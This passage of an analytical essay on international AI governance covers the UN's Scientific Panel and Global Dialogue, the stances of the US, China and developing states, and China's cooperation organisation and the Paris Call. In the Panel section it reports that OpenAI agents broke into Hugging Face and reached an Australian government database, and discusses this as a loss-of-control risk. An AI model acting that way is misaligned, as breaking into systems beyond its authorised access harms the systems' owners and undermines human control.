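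A few governments would probably see the evidence, while the rest would be told only whether a model had passed. Kenya, for example, might not learn what the threshold was or whether anyone had tested the model in Swahili. It would then have joined an agreement on capabilities without being able to tell whether a developer had complied.

Part of this problem has a technical solution. The London participants favoured cryptographic commitments, in which a developer publishes a short code computed from its test records before release. If anyone later alters the records, they no longer match the code, so an inspector could detect the change even years afterwards. But someone still has to be allowed to read the records, and a matching code does not show that the tests were good.

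Governments could also keep secret only the details of a test that are dangerous to publish. In an uplift study, the exact task may be dangerous to publish, but the number of participants, the success rates, the languages and the threshold usually are not. Countries that cannot see the task could help choose the testers who have access to it.

Membership is the harder problem. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes leaving safety thresholds to a small group, the eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration. Ten of them have no frontier developer, so lacking one would not in itself keep a country out. But the group includes no African or Latin American state. It also excludes China, whose open-weight models many of the excluded countries use.

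A country outside such a group would be better off asking for the measured uplift than for a certificate. If the group set its threshold at 20 percentage points and a developer reported 15, the certificate would show only that the model had passed. If Kenya had the figure, it could apply its own limit of 10 points to the models its government buys.

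## Can the UN or another body give every state a part?

Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, so it is the obvious place to involve countries that smaller groups leave out. In August 2025 its General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it. Neither can impose duties on states or companies. In 2026 China and France launched alternatives with far fewer members.

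### The scientific panel

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026) reports that three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies) reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026.

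The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. The resolution that created the Panel six months earlier had passed without a vote, but by February the United States strongly objected, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The appointments went ahead because no state has a veto in the Assembly.

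IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists experts from Nigeria, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal and Uganda, and two each from Germany and the United States. The experts come from a wider range of countries than the members of most bodies that write AI rules. But the members are independent experts, so a Ugandan scientist on the Panel does not speak for Uganda's government.

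The Panel published a preliminary report in the summer of 2026. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the Panel warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, either by itself or when used by people who mean harm. The Panel published its first thematic brief, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, on 21 September.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allowed it to. The Panel found all three conditions in the Hugging Face incident. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but concludes that stopping the agents involved does not guarantee that people can control more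 capable ones. Because a local failure could spread across borders, the Panel suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated a company's poor oversight as a technical mystery and neglected corporate liability. They also call the Panel opaque. The first objection is partly unfair, since the Panel names neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Still, whether the Panel emphasises corporate negligence or a technical problem matters to states without a frontier developer. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University, notes that an OpenAI agent also accessed an Australian government database of health statistics. If the company was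 careless, Australia may be able to seek damages under existing law. If the cause lies in how developers train agents, the training has to change, and Australia has much less power over that.

### What the Dialogue has produced

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees and delegations from 163 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. Even on the lower count, only about 30 UN members can have been absent, so most of the 118 countries that had taken part in none of the seven earlier initiatives must have attended.

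The meeting was never meant to produce a treaty, as GDN Online reported at the time. It led to an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw views converging in four areas:

- AI could do much for development if countries build the capacity to use it well;
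- gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from it;
- governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so existing approaches should be interoperable.

These points are too general to tell a developer what to test. They are also the co-chairs' account of a discussion, so no government has committed to the wording. Agreement on human rights looks especially weak. The EJIL: Talk! post found no mention of the subject in the statements of Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to human rights law. According to the post, commitments are more likely on access to AI technology, combined with each country's ability to set conditions on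 that access.

The Dialogue cannot set a capability threshold, open a developer's records or change any country's law. Its second meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task than the first. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says that the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities, so governments will have to accept a shared text. The first co-chairs reported that views still differed on the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance, and these subjects would make up most of that text.

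### What governments demanded in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five statements four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

At that meeting Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She added that they should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News as *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The country's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, told the General Assembly that AI infrastructure depends on minerals such as cobalt, which Congo mines. This gives Congo some bargaining power, but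 most cobalt goes into batteries, so withholding it would hurt carmakers well before it hurt AI developers.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects similar demands. Barbados said every state should have the chance to shape the rules, and South Africa asked for an African role in writing them. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer and affordable access.

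These governments disagreed about what the rules should be. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate pre-emptively. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier development but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A forum that included all of them would not necessarily favour strict rules for developers.

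### The positions of the United States and China

President Trump told the General Assembly that the US government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. In the Security Council, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The American objection rests on a reasonable argument. In a universal body, states that would lose little from slower AI development could outvote the one whose companies would bear most of the losses, and a rival might sign the rules and then ignore them. The United States also needs a UN body less than other states do, because it can already examine its companies' models before release.

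China's stated position is much more favourable to international cooperation. According to a Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council for closer cooperation that gives development and security equal weight. This position has placed few demands on China so far, since neither UN body can make a Chinese developer do anything. A universal forum also gives China a place it lacks in the G7 and the OECD. China's general support for cooperation does not show that it would let outsiders test its models.

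Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and said international dialogue should take place between governments and rest on consensus. Under consensus, any one state can block an agreement.

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. But each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto those decisions. Congo can complain to the Council about a developer state, but the Council cannot act against that state's wishes.

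### Guterres's proposal and its deadline

On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Near-miss reports would fill a gap in EU and Californian law.

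The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines and evaluation methods for frontier systems. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wants AI companies held accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are. As reported, his outline does not specify who would test a model or who could stop its release.

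The timetable is tight. The second Dialogue will take place less than seven months before the deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to take up the proposal. Only governments can adopt it.

Others at the Barbados summit were at least as concerned with capacity. They proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies set up regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. A shared pool would let a small country run or test an open-weight model without buying its own hardware. It would not help the country examine a model that the developer keeps on its own servers.

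### Why the scope of the 2027 review matters

The Global Digital Compact is a framework for cooperation on digital technology that UN members adopted by consensus in 2024. It committed them to holding the Dialogue. Governments are due to review the Compact in September 2027, and the common understandings from the second Dialogue will feed into that review.

Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that a procedural decision about the review's scope could settle much of the UN's future role in AI. In a narrow review, governments would only check progress on the Compact's paragraphs. In a broad one, they could also examine other arrangements, such as the G7's Hiroshima code, the network of AI institutes and China's new organisation. Each of these chooses its own members and gives outsiders no standing. Kenya, for example, has no formal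 way to comment on a G7 text, but could do so in a broad review.

The review could not force the G7 to change its code, so Schoemaker, who works for the UN's university, may overstate what is at stake. A broad review could also provoke stronger American opposition. But a narrow one would give excluded states almost nothing new, because the rules that affect them most come from outside the UN.

Even a broad review would help only the governments that can prepare for it. Schoemaker points out that some delegations lack the expertise to follow a technical process and that some governments cannot afford to send anyone. The UN has proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. If the fund were split equally among the 118 countries that had no part in the earlier initiatives, each would get about $25 million, roughly a fifth of the planned funding of the UK's AI Security Institute.

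### China's organisation and the Paris Call

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) and Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) both give this figure. France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, signed by six countries and ten companies.

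| | UN Panel and Dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all UN members | 29 countries, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies |
| Developer states | United States and China | China | None |
| Powers | Assess evidence and hold discussions | Promote cooperation | None, as the promises are voluntary |
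| Funding | $3 billion fund for AI proposed | No figure in Xinhua's report | A declaration, with no organisation to fund |

Schoemaker describes the Shanghai organisation as a body for cooperation that does not make rules. Under the agreement, it will be independent, have its headquarters in Shanghai and uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua's report does not cover how members will vote or whether they will have to share test results.

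Membership gives Laos or Pakistan a seat beside a developer state from the beginning, which neither has in the G7. It may also bring training and easier access to Chinese models. The main risk is dependence. If China pays for most of the work, it will probably have the most influence over what the organisation does. Members might also find American models harder to obtain, since US officials have already worried about links between Anthropic's partners and China.

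The Paris Call, by contrast, was signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but by neither developer state. The companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. Those alerts could help a small country, which has no other way to learn quickly that a model it uses has failed elsewhere. But the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, as Stanciuc reported in November. Each company can also decide for itself when testing is appropriate. Google and Meta did not sign, so the promise to share alerts does not cover their models.

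States that work through the UN bodies run less risk of depending on one government, but the work can take a lot of effort. A foreign ministry with two technology specialists might spend a year on consultations for the Dialogue while other governments settle the details of model testing in a smaller group.

### Start with a few states or with all of them?

The argument for starting small is mainly about speed. Suppose that each state has a 2% chance of finding a proposed clause unacceptable, that states decide independently, and that any one of them can block it. The chance that the clause survives is:

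10 states: 0.98^10 ≈ 82%

193 states: 0.98^193 ≈ 2%

States often follow their regional groups, so the difference is smaller in practice. Negotiators can also weaken a clause until nobody objects. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says the central tension of a universal process is that the breadth that makes it legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder. A small group can start with members that have the staff to design tests, then add others once the tests work.

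But a small group helps only if it includes the right states. The Paris Call is small, but no developer state belongs to it. The smallest useful group is the United States and China, which have made a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center. That deal may do more to prevent an accident than anything the Dialogue has produced, though it leaves out every other country.

Starting small also disadvantages latecomers. The G7 had finished the Hiroshima code before other governments could join its Friends Group, and Congo's complaint about receiving standards written by others describes the same situation. Inviting guests only reduces the problem, because the hosts choose whom to invite. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that France involved Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in the G7's discussions in 2026, but the next host may choose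 different guests.

Some proposals fall between the two approaches. In September Finland and Norway issued a call for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, which 22 leaders supported at its launch. They also want governments to explore creating an international institution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). A narrow subject makes universal agreement easier, but the ban Amodei described covers how people use models and would not by itself oblige Anthropic to change one.

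### What a body without binding powers can do

Defenders of the UN bodies argue that shared evidence and legitimacy are valuable even without enforcement. A Kenyan regulator that wants a developer to explain an incident could cite the Panel's findings instead of running its own investigation. A developer would also find it harder to dismiss the findings of 40 experts from every region than a report by a rival government.

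Climate policy offers a precedent, and Guterres has compared the two debates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, although the scientists could not bind anyone. But outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, whereas they cannot fully test a closed model without the developer's cooperation, which the AI Panel has no legal power to demand. The Panel's brief on Hugging Face also appeared about two months after the break-in, which is fast for the UN but too slow for anyone trying to stop the next attack.

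Legitimacy depends partly on whether influential states accept the process. The American vote against the Panel's members weakens the Panel's claim to speak to every government, though 117 votes in favour still give it broader backing than the G7 or the Paris Call has.

The two approaches could also work together. A small group of institutes could design the tests, while the Dialogue pressed them to publish the settings, languages and results that other governments need. Other states would get information and a chance to object, but the institutes would still decide what to test, and other states would have no vote on the method.

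Schoemaker proposes that governments also use the UN to review one another's conduct in turn, as they already do on human rights. Kenya, for example, could ask the United States which foreign governments learn about a dangerous model before its release. The United States could decline to answer, but it would have to do so in public.
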